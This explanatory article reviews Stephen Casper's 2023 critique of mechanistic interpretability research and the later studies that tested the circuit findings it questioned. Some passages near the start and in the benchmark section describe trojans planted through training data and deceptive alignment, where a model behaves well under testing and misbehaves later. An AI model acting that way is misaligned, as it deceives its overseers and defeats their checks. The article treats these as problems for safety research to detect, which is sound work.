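# Stephen Casper's 2023 critique of mechanistic interpretability in AI safety ("EIS VI")

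## What the post argues and which work it targets

"EIS VI: Critiques of Mechanistic Interpretability Work in AI Safety" is a February 2023 essay by Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by reverse-engineering the computation inside it. Many people worried about the dangers of advanced AI had hoped it would help. Casper, who worked on interpretability himself, argued that its best-known papers relied on convenient examples and easy problems, required a lot of expert labour, and had produced little that engineers could use. The essay is the sixth of twelve in his Engineer's Interpretability Sequence ("EIS"), posted on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked websites where AI safety researchers discuss their work.

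### Neurons, attention heads and circuits

A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the outputs improve. The basic unit is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function f:

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

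The resulting number is the neuron's activation on that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as its inputs. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, also contain attention heads. At each position in a text, an attention head computes how much weight to give each earlier position and carries information forward from those with high weights.

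A neural network's weights are learned in training, so nobody knows in advance what a given neuron does. Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally, such as a curve in an image or a person's name in a sentence. A circuit is a small part of the network, made up of some neurons or attention heads and their connections, that is supposed to carry out one task. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features, which complicates this work.

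Interpretability is of interest for safety because ordinary testing can miss faults. Developers usually judge a model by its score on a set of test examples, and a model can score well for bad reasons. In a 2023 interview with the AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan, Casper described interpretability as a second way to find bugs and guide their repair. Faults that appear only on rare inputs are hard to find by testing. One example is a trojan, a weakness that an attacker plants through the training data and that stays inactive until a particular trigger appears. Another is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing but would misbehave once some later condition holds. Someone who understands the model's internal mechanism might find such a fault without first finding its trigger.

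Some researchers hope to use interpretability to verify models as well as to find bugs, by arguing from a model's mechanism that it will always, or never, do a certain thing. A weaker version of that hope persisted in 2025, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that better interpretability could help people bound the range of a model's possible errors.

### From Distill to Anthropic and Redwood

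The work Casper criticises grew out of Distill, an online machine learning journal known for interactive articles. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Chris Olah and colleagues generated synthetic images to show what different parts of an image-recognition network respond to. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short companion announcement, describes how early layers detect edges and later ones build textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.

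Three years later, the aim had grown from looking at neurons to explaining how they work together. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), then at OpenAI, proposed that networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect those features, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models. *Thread: Circuits* (Cammarata, Carter and colleagues, 2020) introduced the series of follow-up articles in Distill.

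Olah co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and brought the approach there, where it was applied to language models instead of image models. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* cites the Distill series as its inspiration and aims to reverse-engineer transformers into computer programs that people can understand. Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, also worked on circuits. It developed causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation of a circuit by replacing the activations that should not matter if the explanation is true and checking whether the behaviour stays the same.

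In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*, posted on 9 February, Casper (2023) called 2022 an inflection point and cited several efforts to bring more people into the field, including Redwood's REMIX programme. A dataset of interpretability papers from inside and outside the safety community already had 5,199 entries. Casper argued that all this research was not very productive and might stay that way, a claim he described as "intentionally baitey". He planned a new instalment every day or so, and the critique of mechanistic work followed later that month. Olah and Neel Nanda, another prominent researcher in the field, were among those criticised. Both discussed and commented on the critique before publication, and Nanda corrected a misreading of one of the target papers in an earlier draft.

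### The standard behind the criticism

Casper's complaints depend on his view of what interpretability is for, which he explains with a parable in *EIS II*. In 2015, users found that a Google image service often labelled black people as gorillas. Casper imagines two researchers who want to fix this. Alice, a brilliant mechanistic researcher, finds the neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces and writes a paper with five types of evidence for her account. When someone edits the model as her hypothesis suggests, it starts to classify many gorillas as humans. Bob knows nothing about neural networks. He looks at the training data, notices that it includes few black people, and suggests collecting more representative data and retraining, which mostly solves the problem.

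Casper argues that all methods should be judged by the same standard. He treats interpretability tools as interchangeable with anything else that helps people describe, test or repair a model. He considers "This model handles 85% of the data correctly" and "these neurons form a circuit for X" the same kind of claim, and he values each by what people can do with it.

The parable is weak evidence because Casper made up both outcomes. One commenter pointed out that Google's actual remedy, at least as of 2018, was to stop the system from labelling anything a gorilla. Another compared mechanistic interpretability to early electric cars, which were worse than petrol cars in every respect except their promise, and which people sensibly judged more gently. This comparison addresses the central disagreement, because Casper's rule is better suited to choosing between tools for use today than between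 research programmes that may take decades to produce results.

In the interview with Filan, Casper granted that basic science might one day yield a rich understanding of networks, but said that people had been making the same promises since about 2017 without remarkable progress. He also argued that applications help show whether a field is making progress, and that if powerful AI might come soon, many people should be working on tools that could be ready in time.

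Casper discusses what counts as a good test of a tool in the third post in the sequence, where he sorts evaluation into three grades. His example is a neuron whose visualisation looks like dogs.

- **Intuition.** The researcher looks at the picture and declares it a dog neuron. That is a hypothesis presented as a conclusion.
- **Weak or ad hoc tests.** The researcher runs some photographs through the network and finds that the neuron responds more to dogs than to other things. The measurement is real, but the neuron could be doing something more complicated, and researchers who each invent their own test can choose one that flatters their method.
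- **Engineering tasks.** The researcher removes the neuron, and the network can no longer classify dogs, including dogs in unfamiliar kinds of image, while it does everything else as well as before.

To get the top grade, a tool must be competitive with other methods at helping a person or an automated process do one of three things: predict how a system will handle new kinds of input, for instance by finding a trojan; make edits that control what the system does; or replace the system with a simpler reverse-engineered program, decision tree or small network.

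To show that the field fell short, Casper looked at all four papers with "interpretability" in their titles accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. He judged that none connected its method to anything of practical value. The sample is small and includes no work from the circuits tradition, so it supports his criticism of interpretability in general more than his case against mechanistic work.

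Casper also offered a positive example, a benchmark he had built with colleagues. They planted 12 trojans in an image classifier and tested nine methods that generate images meant to reveal the triggers, measuring how often each helped people identify the right trigger in a multiple-choice test. A trigger may not appear anywhere in the available data, so nobody can find it just by examining the model's mistakes. Even the better methods had average success rates below 50%, and three of the four versions of feature visualisation did poorly.

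In the comments on Casper's first post, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, discussed whether a shortage of practical tools means that the research is failing. He argued that the shortage is not very worrying if researchers have a clear plan in which tools arrive only after certain missing pieces. He found it more worrying if they have only a rough idea that this sort of thing has to help, which he thought was very common. Nanda offered Anthropic's work on superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them share neurons, as a possible example of a clear plan. Anthropic's team was working on superposition because it stood in the way of finding circuits in language models.

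### The charges and their targets

With that standard in hand, Casper makes four charges in EIS VI:

1. **Cherry-picking.** Papers build their arguments on selected examples, without rigorous evaluation or any correction for the number of hypotheses tried.
2. **Toy models and tasks.** Researchers study small networks or simple tasks, where a person can guess the mechanism in advance.
3. **A lack of scalability.** Human experts generate the explanations by hand, at great effort.
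4. **Failing to do useful things.** The work has not produced competitive tools for real problems.

He does not direct every charge at every paper, but holds that at least one applies to each. The papers he discusses are these:

- *Feature Visualization*, on images that show what a neuron responds to.
- Olah and colleagues on features and circuits in image models.
- Cammarata and colleagues (2020), on how an image model detects curves.
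- Elhage and colleagues (2021), on attention heads in small transformers.
- Elhage and colleagues (2022), on a language model designed to have neurons that people find easier to interpret.
- Olsson and colleagues (2022), on induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and retrieve what came after it.
- Wang and colleagues (2022), on how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, works out which name should end a sentence.
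- Nanda and colleagues (2023), on a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face.

Casper adds that his points apply "somewhat" to the research agendas of Anthropic, Redwood, the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the AI alignment company Conjecture. The inclusion of ARC is debatable. In a comment on the opening post, Greenblatt objected that ARC was not directly trying to improve human understanding of how models work. ARC is included because Casper defines interpretability broadly.

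The charge that safety researchers renamed findings already in the academic literature, which readers associate with EIS VI, comes from the preceding instalment, *EIS V*. "Hard to falsify", another complaint associated with the post, is a reader's summary of several of Casper's arguments, not a heading in EIS VI. He argues that authors rely on intuition, that a large network offers a great many subnetworks to choose from, and that an account of a circuit may hold only for the sentences its authors picked. Leavitt and Morcos made the complaint explicitly in an earlier paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), which argued that reliance on intuition had in some cases already caused illusory progress.

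### What Casper concedes

Casper's post is less harsh than a summary of its criticism suggests. He calls the research valuable and says it was foundational to his own thinking. He praises Wang and colleagues for their ablation tests, in which they switched off parts of the network to see what depended on them. He thinks Cammarata and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues were thorough enough to leave little plausible doubt about how their networks worked. He also grants that all the works he discusses make fairly compelling cases for the mechanisms they propose.

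That last concession weakens the cherry-picking charge, at least as a reason to think the published explanations are false. It doesn't affect the rest of the critique, because someone could correctly explain how a tiny transformer does clock arithmetic and still have no method that works on the models people worry about.

Casper accepts exploratory research but objects to it taking up the largest share of the effort. He asks that people who do it label it as exploratory and be able to explain how it could plausibly lead to something practical. He went further when he told Filan that mechanistic interpretability was one of two kinds of tool uniquely equipped to deal with deceptive alignment. The other was latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well while someone disturbs its internal activations.

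Casper is much less hopeful about verification. He argues briefly that a guarantee has to cover every input in some range, yet neural networks regularly behave in completely unexpected ways after small changes to the input, often too small for a person to see. Computer scientists had been working on formal guarantees for neural networks for years, and their methods had not entered mainstream engineering practice either.

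On its own, this shows that verification is hard but doesn't rule out a contribution from mechanistic work. A 2019 study that Casper described in the interview strengthens the point. Researchers altered images very slightly so that a network would assign each one to a wrong class, then labelled the images with that class. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to people, yet a new network trained on these images learned to classify unaltered ones. The invisible changes therefore carried information that networks use, and an explanation limited to features people recognise could omit it. Filan suggested that people might eventually understand such patterns, as they do a strange regularity in mathematics once somebody finds the proof. Casper agreed that this could happen, but thought researchers would probably need different basic terms to describe what a network is doing.

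## Cherry-picked examples, toy tasks and circuits that are hard to test

Casper charges mechanistic interpretability research with cherry-picking. A trained network contains thousands of neurons and far more subnetworks, which are subsets of its neurons and connections. A researcher who looks through many of them and publishes only the ones with a neat explanation may be publishing coincidences.

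Suppose a researcher examines 1,000 candidate circuits, none of which does the job it seems to do, and each has a 1% chance of looking coherent by accident. About 10 will look coherent, and readers who see only those 10 won't know about the other 990. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence when more candidates have been tried. Under the Bonferroni correction, someone who runs 1,000 tests and wants at most a 1% chance of any false alarm must hold each test to a threshold of 0.001%. Another remedy is to test the 10 circuits on fresh data, where each fluke has only a 1% chance of passing again.

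Casper complains that in *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues picked out groups of neurons whose connections looked meaningful and built explanations on them without correcting for the number of hypotheses. He calls their account of a curve-detecting circuit a great hypothesis. He also notes that they acknowledged that explanations found this way sometimes fail to generalise.

### Pictures of what a neuron responds to

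His other example is feature visualization, which adjusts the pixels of an image until it excites a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. The cover picture of the 2017 article shows images that are easy to describe. Casper sets beside it some murkier ones from a deep layer of another image model, which he took from OpenAI Microscope, a public collection of such pictures, and says from experience that these are typical. (That comparison is informal too.)

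He then discusses one neuron from the article. The authors thought its visualizations showed cats, foxes and car hoods, but to Casper the car hoods looked more like pool tables. The authors supported their interpretation with dataset examples, which are real photographs that strongly activate the neuron. Casper asks why people shouldn't just use the photographs. When Borowski and colleagues (2020) had people predict how neurons would respond to images, dataset examples helped more than visualizations did.

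A commenter answered that the 2017 article had already dealt with this. It showed neurons that fire on similar photographs but whose optimised images suggest they respond to different features. A photograph of a dog also contains fur, ears and a background, and doesn't show which of these a neuron is responding to. Casper accepted that visualizations can add something to examples, and said he had never heard anyone claim they were simply better. He still wanted a rigorous test on a task. The Borowski experiment therefore counts against using visualizations on their own, but doesn't settle how much they add to photographs.

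### The Mary and John sentence

Researchers also choose which tasks to study. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, investigated how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

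1. Identify all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the remaining name (Mary).

The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups, and three of the groups match these steps. Duplicate token heads detect that the second "John" repeats an earlier word. S-inhibition heads use that signal to make later heads attend less to "John", and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

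Casper's counterexample begins "Alice reminded Bob that it was Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wanted roller skates." In the next sentence, Bob gives roller skates to someone, and the model has to supply the name. Bob and Charlie each appear twice, so the algorithm removes both and outputs "Alice". Casper checked that GPT-2 small gives the right answer, "Charlie".

Wang and colleagues therefore explained a narrower task than indirect object identification, namely how GPT-2 small picks the unrepeated name in sentences built from 15 templates. The model must also have another way of identifying indirect objects. The example doesn't show that their explanation is wrong for the template sentences.

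Casper also complains that the papers give no details on how they selected their tasks. That is a little unfair to Wang and colleagues, who say they chose theirs because it is linguistically meaningful and "admits an interpretable algorithm". But the second reason supports his larger point. If researchers pick a task because a person can already see a simple solution, their success is weak evidence that they could succeed on tasks where nobody can see one.

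He thinks the other well-known cases have the same problem. The curve circuit detects edges from pixels and curves from edges, as one would expect. An induction head can be described as a machine with only two states. In the modular addition work, the researchers knew the arithmetic before they examined the network. Casper objects that people use neural networks for problems they can't write a program for, so dangerous failures in advanced systems are unlikely to have such simple mechanisms.

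Wang and colleagues used their explanation to predict that, if the model relies on detecting repetition, sentences that mention both names twice should confuse it. When they added a sentence about Mary having a good day, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from under 1%. An extra mention of John did not worsen its performance. This is the kind of evidence Casper asks for, although Wang and colleagues admitted that someone could have found these sentences without knowing about the circuit.

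### Subnetworks that work in isolation

Even a subnetwork that performs a task perfectly may not explain anything. Casper cites Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), who showed that removing unhelpful connections can make a network with random weights perform a task, without any change to the remaining weights. Someone who found the resulting subnetwork might call it the circuit for that task, but the original network couldn't do the task at all, and the ability came from choosing which connections to keep.

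Casper asked his readers whether this could account for the Mary and John result. A commenter on EIS V asked why such a subnetwork shouldn't generalise. Casper replied that it might, but his point was that a subnetwork that seems to do something in isolation doesn't necessarily do it in the full network.

Wang and colleagues have a partial defence, because they also intervened on the full model. Their method, path patching, runs the model on one sentence but replaces the signal along a chosen path with the signal from another sentence, to see how the output changes. This is evidence about what the heads do in context. However, when they knocked out all the name mover heads at once, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated.

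The same commenter defended toy problems more generally, saying that in a huge number of cases in science, solving them led to theories that helped with real problems. Casper did not dispute this history, but replied that toy problems in this field may be fundamentally easier than real ones.

### Two networks that the solvers had not chosen

In the next instalment, EIS VII, Casper set a challenge to address the selection problem. He invented two secret rules, trained a small network on each, and asked researchers to recover the rules by mechanistic methods. The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes, with about 96% accuracy on test images. The second was a one-layer transformer that took a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 112 and output 0 or 1, with about 97% accuracy on pairs it hadn't seen in training. He and Nanda offered $750 to charity for each solution.

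Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the first within a few months. They plotted each image's activations in a late layer of 200 neurons along the two directions of greatest variation, and the points formed a V. Images along one arm resembled a particular handwritten 1, and those along the other resembled its negative, with light and dark swapped. Images near the corner belonged to class 0. They found that 48 of the neurons detected the 1, 31 detected the negative and 121 did nothing useful.

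They then tested this account by switching off the detectors for the negative. This reduced the network's performance to chance on images that resembled the negative and barely affected it on the others. In a causal scrubbing test, they swapped activations between images that their explanation treated as equivalent, and 93–94% of the network's labels stayed the same. The explanation also fitted Casper's rule, which put images very close to or very far from one particular 1 in class 1 and everything in between in class 0.

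In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. He regretted showing that particular 1 as a hint, because it let another person find the rule just by playing with the model. But he was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have found the rule without it.

Their result for the transformer was less tidy. When they fixed every attention head's pattern at its average, the network still gave the same answer 92.9% of the time, so they treated attention as unimportant. The rest of the network seemed to compute two filters over the grid of number pairs and output 1 only where both were satisfied. Causal scrubbing based on this account preserved about 94% of the answers. However, the account didn't recover Casper's rule, a mixture of squares, square roots and remainders. They argued that nobody could recover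 the rule from the network, because it had memorised the shapes in the grid and filled in the gaps from nearby points.

Casper therefore declared the second challenge solved "with an asterisk". Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't see this as a failure, because they aimed to explain what the network does, and it hadn't learned the rule. Casper partly agreed, but he thought the result counted against the belief that networks contain neat programs that researchers can find, and against the hope that people could learn about the world by interpreting a network.

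Another researcher then examined the same transformer and came to a different view. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* describes a network that colours the grid row by row. Some neurons colour a whole row red, and others colour part of it red or blue from one side. Attention matters in this account. When all eight heads were fixed at their averages, the answers matched the original network's 92.9% of the time, but leaving two heads free raised this to 98.9%.

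The evidence for the row-painting neurons is less secure. The author picked four of the network's 1,024 neurons and found that their sum alone reproduced 98.7% of its answers. But there are about 45 billion ways to choose four neurons from 1,024, so the result should be corrected for selection. The author was not certain of the explanation, and pointed out that if it was right and the earlier one wrong, causal scrubbing had missed the mistake. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a network could colour by rows and still interpolate to find where the colours change. Casper found the new analysis compelling and thought the contrast made an interesting case study.

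The challenges are good evidence that these methods can work on problems the researchers didn't pick, but weak evidence about large models, because both networks were, in Casper's words, "completely toy".

### How the Mary and John circuit held up

Later researchers tested the Mary and John circuit more than almost any other. The basic measure is faithfulness, or how closely the circuit alone matches the full model. Experimenters replace the activations outside the circuit, often with averages from other sentences. They then measure the gap between the raw scores for the right and wrong names and compare it with the full model's gap. In the original paper, the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's gap.

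That figure depends heavily on how it is measured. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) got a typical score well over 100% when they replaced the signals on individual connections instead of the whole output of each head. The score also changed with the number of sentences used for the averages, and varied widely from one sentence to the next. Some of this variation is reasonable, because different replacements test different things. Setting activations to zero also removes the information that a name should come next, while using averages from similar sentences keeps it. But a faithfulness score means little unless the researchers say exactly how they got it.

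Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied the kind of statistics that Casper had found missing. They set three strict tests:

- The circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outscore each other on a random example.
- Once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's.
- The circuit should have no unnecessary connections. (This test includes a Bonferroni correction for the number of connections tried.)

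Two circuits that programmers had built into networks by hand passed all three tests. Of the four that researchers discovered in trained models, the induction circuit passed two and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed one. The Mary and John circuit passed none. Even so, Shi and colleagues concluded that the discovered circuits were "far from being random subnetworks". This answers the worst version of the cherry-picking charge, that such circuits are flukes, but they are still well short of complete explanations.

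The sentences that mention both names twice show one way the explanation falls short. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) compared the circuit with the full model on these sentences. The table gives the average of the right name's score minus the wrong name's score, so higher is better.

| Names in the sentence | Full model | Circuit alone |
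|---|---|---|
| Mary once, John twice | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Mary twice, John twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The three-step algorithm should fail when both names repeat, but the circuit does better than the model it is supposed to explain. This happens because experimenters isolate the circuit by cutting the paths that carry information about Mary's repetition to the duplicate token heads, so only John's repetition gets through and the circuit outputs Mary. In the full model, both signals get through and compete. This illustrates Casper's warning about subnetworks in isolation.

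In the same study, Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits for the harder sentences and found the same 26 heads, with 10 or 20 connections added to the original 110. The heads therefore helped with sentences beyond the original templates, although the study didn't test any like the one about Charlie.

More recently, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) examined the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 sentences of the original type. When the researchers replaced everything outside the published circuit with averages, the circuit's answer matched the model's on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The model makes so few errors on this task that a circuit can miss nearly all of them and still have an excellent average score.

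When the researchers restored attention heads at 63 positions where the published circuit leaves them out, the enlarged circuit reproduced 75% of the model's errors on fresh sentences, up from 14%, and lost less than half a percentage point of agreement on correct answers. Part of the missing explanation involved the object being given. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the information from a word like "bone" with that from "snack", the circuit switched back to the right name in 107 of 137 newly reproduced errors. The original three-step algorithm has no step that uses the object. A circuit needs to explain cases like these to be useful for debugging a model.

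### Several circuits for one task

More than one circuit can also match the model well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had learned XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Different algorithms also got perfect scores on the field's standard intervention test.

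Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2. They searched for a subnetwork that could do the Mary and John task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. Both subnetworks scored 100% with everything else in the model set to zero. Each used about 4% of the model's connections, and they shared only 96 of the 2,351 connections in the two combined.

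This doesn't mean that the model contains two complete and independent mechanisms. The searches rewarded picking the right name, so they may have run into the pruning problem that Ramanujan and colleagues had demonstrated. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when they only had to do the task, and by 34% when they had to match the model's whole output distribution. Chen and colleagues also found a subnetwork of three connections that scored 86.7%. When they banned all three, they could no longer find a good circuit for the whole task, though they could if they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks. They conclude that discovered circuits are meaningful, but that researchers should stop presenting any one of them as *the* mechanism.

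The same question arises for small groups of neurons in newer models. The interpretability company Goodfire changed a language model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba" by removing 18 neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tried similar interventions on groups of 12 neurons in three smaller models, testing all 4,096 subsets of each group. For 17 of the 28 questions where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened mostly when the model was less sure of its answer. The samples are small, and Yavuz did not test Goodfire's neurons.

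Another experiment in the same paper shows that comparing selected neurons with random ones, a standard control, can easily mislead. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero weakened a model's answers to questions about capital cities, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. This difference doesn't establish that the selected neurons carry the relevant knowledge. When Yavuz replaced their activations with those from questions about other capitals, the answers barely changed. The activations were nearly the same whatever the question, so the model's answers depended on these neurons, but there was no sign that the neurons held information about any particular city.

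The lack of a unique explanation matters more for some purposes than for others. Méloux and colleagues suggest that it could be enough for an explanation to help people predict or control the model, which is close to Casper's own standard. Two different circuits can both be useful in that way. The problem is more serious for verification, because showing that one circuit is harmless doesn't rule out another that produces the behaviour people are worried about.

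## Known results under new names, and explanations that do not scale

In EIS V, Casper accuses AI safety researchers of neglecting interpretability work done elsewhere. He had often heard people in the safety community advise newcomers to start projects rather than spend much time on the literature. In a survey of the field that he co-wrote in 2022, only one of 21 subsections was about circuits, and safety researchers had done a significant part of the work in only four. He argues that this isolation led safety researchers to rename or reinvent existing ideas and kept them from seeing how hard their programme would be to scale.

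### Superposition and entanglement

Casper's main example is the polysemantic neuron. Olah and colleagues described such neurons in 2017, and in 2020 they named them polysemantic and introduced the idea of superposition. Casper traces the problem back to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who wrote in 2012 about "entanglement", where a network mixes separate factors across the same neurons. By 2022, research on disentanglement was extensive enough for a survey.

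The newer words had a history too. In 2016, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues studied word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. They called words with several meanings polysemous, and found that the embedding of such a word is roughly a weighted sum, or superposition, of one vector for each meaning:

v(tie) ≈ a₁ · v(necktie) + a₂ · v(drawn match) + …

They recovered the separate meanings by sparse coding, which rewrites each vector as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Sparse autoencoders, which safety researchers later used to separate the meanings mixed in polysemantic neurons, do much the same thing with a small trained network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in their survey of mechanistic interpretability, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that sparse autoencoders build directly on decades of such work.

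Casper complains that the 2017 and 2020 articles barely engaged with research on entanglement. Most of that research concerned autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it, but he doesn't see why this should matter, since a classifier can use the compressed version. He also notes that Elhage and colleagues discussed earlier work much more thoroughly in 2022.

The safety researchers did add something, because superposition offers a reason for the mixing that entanglement describes. A layer of n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. If the directions for two features have an overlap (dot product) of 0.1, then one feature active at strength 1 also registers as 0.1 on the other. If both features are rare, they will seldom occur together, and the network may gain more from storing the extra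 feature than it loses through interference. This explanation predicts that networks will pack unrelated features together more when they are short of room.

One commenter on EIS V thought it normal for two groups to study the same idea under different names, and said that different names can help distinguish different interpretations. The commenter also argued that almost any paper looks unoriginal if someone examines it closely enough in hindsight, and that Casper hadn't pointed to an older paper on entanglement that made the same points as Anthropic's with similar experiments. Casper replied that his complaint went beyond missing citations. He said the 2017 and 2020 articles had started a line of research that caused confusion and redundant work, and that the two vocabularies had confused him personally. He added that the disentanglement literature had produced valuable methods for designing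 interpretable networks, while safety researchers had not.

Another commenter defended reinvention, arguing that people don't see every consequence of what they already know, so new terms for an old idea can act as a shortcut. Casper agreed that reframing can be productive, but saw no evidence that it had been in these cases. He still didn't name an older paper that matched the Anthropic experiments, so his evidence supports a charge of poor scholarship better than one of duplicated results.

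### Two methods with older relatives

Anthropic's softmax linear unit is an activation function, the non-linear step in a neuron, that makes neurons in the same layer compete. It multiplies each neuron's input by that neuron's share of an exponential total:

output of neuron i = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ))

With four neurons, inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0 become about 3.8, 0, 0 and 0, while inputs of 1, 1, 1 and 1 become 0.25 each. A feature therefore keeps more of its strength in one neuron than spread over four. Casper pointed out that this is a form of lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours, and that other researchers had already used it to reduce entanglement. AlexNet, a famous image classifier from 2012, contained a version. He thought the Anthropic paper included very little about this work, which made the technique look more novel than it was.

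The new part was the result in language models. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that SoLU raised the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis from 35% to 60% without hurting performance, although it may have made some other features even harder to find. Casper dismissed that measurement as a textbook example of evaluation by intuition.

His objections to contrast-consistent search are milder. Burns and colleagues developed this method in 2022 to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to recognise true statements without anyone labelling them. They write each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The probe gives the two versions probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being true, and training minimises

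(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term pushes the probabilities to add up to 1, since exactly one version is true. The second keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 every time.

Casper called the approach promising and his complaints nitpicks. He would have named it contrastive probing and described it as self-supervised, because it needs paired true and false statements. He also wanted the paper to engage with earlier research on probes, some of which was unsupervised. He didn't say that anyone had already used such pairs to look for truth, so the charge of rediscovery mostly doesn't apply here.

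### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

A commenter gave the best example of parallel work. Casper had called causal scrubbing an exciting approach, and the commenter pointed out that Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts had been publishing closely related research since 2020 under the name "causal abstraction".

In Geiger's approach, an explanation is a small program that should behave like the network when corresponding values in both are changed. For example, the explanation of a network that adds three numbers might be that it first computes S = x + y and then S + z. To test this, the experimenter runs the network on (4, 5, 6), where S is 9, and copies the activations thought to hold S into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the explanation is right, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

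Causal scrubbing uses the same kind of swap, but only where the explanation implies that the answer should not change. The experimenter could take S from a run on (3, 0, 8), where S is also 3, and check that the network still outputs 6.

One of the causal scrubbing authors replied that the team had known Geiger's work well and thought it importantly different, but had apparently forgotten to cite it in their post. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) then found that the groups had reached similar answers mostly independently, and that each method accepts some explanations that the other rejects. For example, causal scrubbing always accepts an "explanation" in which every piece of information in the network matters, because it then permits no swaps, while Geiger's method can reject it. But causal scrubbing can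 treat each path through the network separately, which lets the experimenter mix more inputs in a single test. Both methods check only the final output, so both can accept invented steps that have no effect on it.

The two teams built different tools but shared the central idea and the basic experiment. This is a closer match than Casper showed for superposition. Geiger's group later described causal scrubbing, path patching and several other methods in the common language of causal abstraction.

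The communities have also moved closer together. Casper and Geiger co-wrote a 2025 agenda for the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), with Nanda, researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and academics from MIT, Harvard and elsewhere. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in September 2025. A month earlier, Anthropic and Goodfire had planned a meeting of academic and industry researchers. In a discussion paper for that meeting, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) wrote that everyone in the field was used to responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal.

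Barez and colleagues, in a 2026 survey with Bengio among its senior advisers, count much pre-2017 research as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability. They compare recent work on circuits with 1990s efforts to extract finite state automata, very simple abstract machines, from neural networks. Researchers in vision and in language had often treated related questions as separate subjects, and in this account the term "mechanistic interpretability" became established as the two groups converged.

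### Who writes the hypothesis?

Casper's argument about scale draws on program synthesis, another literature that he thinks safety researchers neglected. Explaining a network requires proposing a hypothesis about its mechanism and then testing it. Casper thought causal scrubbing might handle the testing. Proposing the hypothesis is the hard part, because a full account of a mechanism is a kind of program. Inferring that program from the network's inputs and outputs is program synthesis or induction. Deriving it from the network's structure is more like translating code from a programming language that nobody can read.

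Both problems are difficult. With 20 possible instructions, there are about 10 trillion ten-step programs and about 100 trillion trillion twenty-step programs. People had only partly automated translation, even between Python and Java, both of which programmers can read. Casper's sources on translation date from 1999 and 2020, before AI systems became good at programming, so this part of his case is dated.

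Because a person can supply the program only on toy tasks, Casper concluded in EIS VI that automating hypothesis generation was the only mechanistic work the safety community should prioritise "at this point in time". Researchers outside that community had already developed automatic ways to turn networks into decision trees or short programs. Casper thought some of these researchers might be ahead of the safety community on its own goals, though he admitted that their methods hadn't scaled to many practical problems either.

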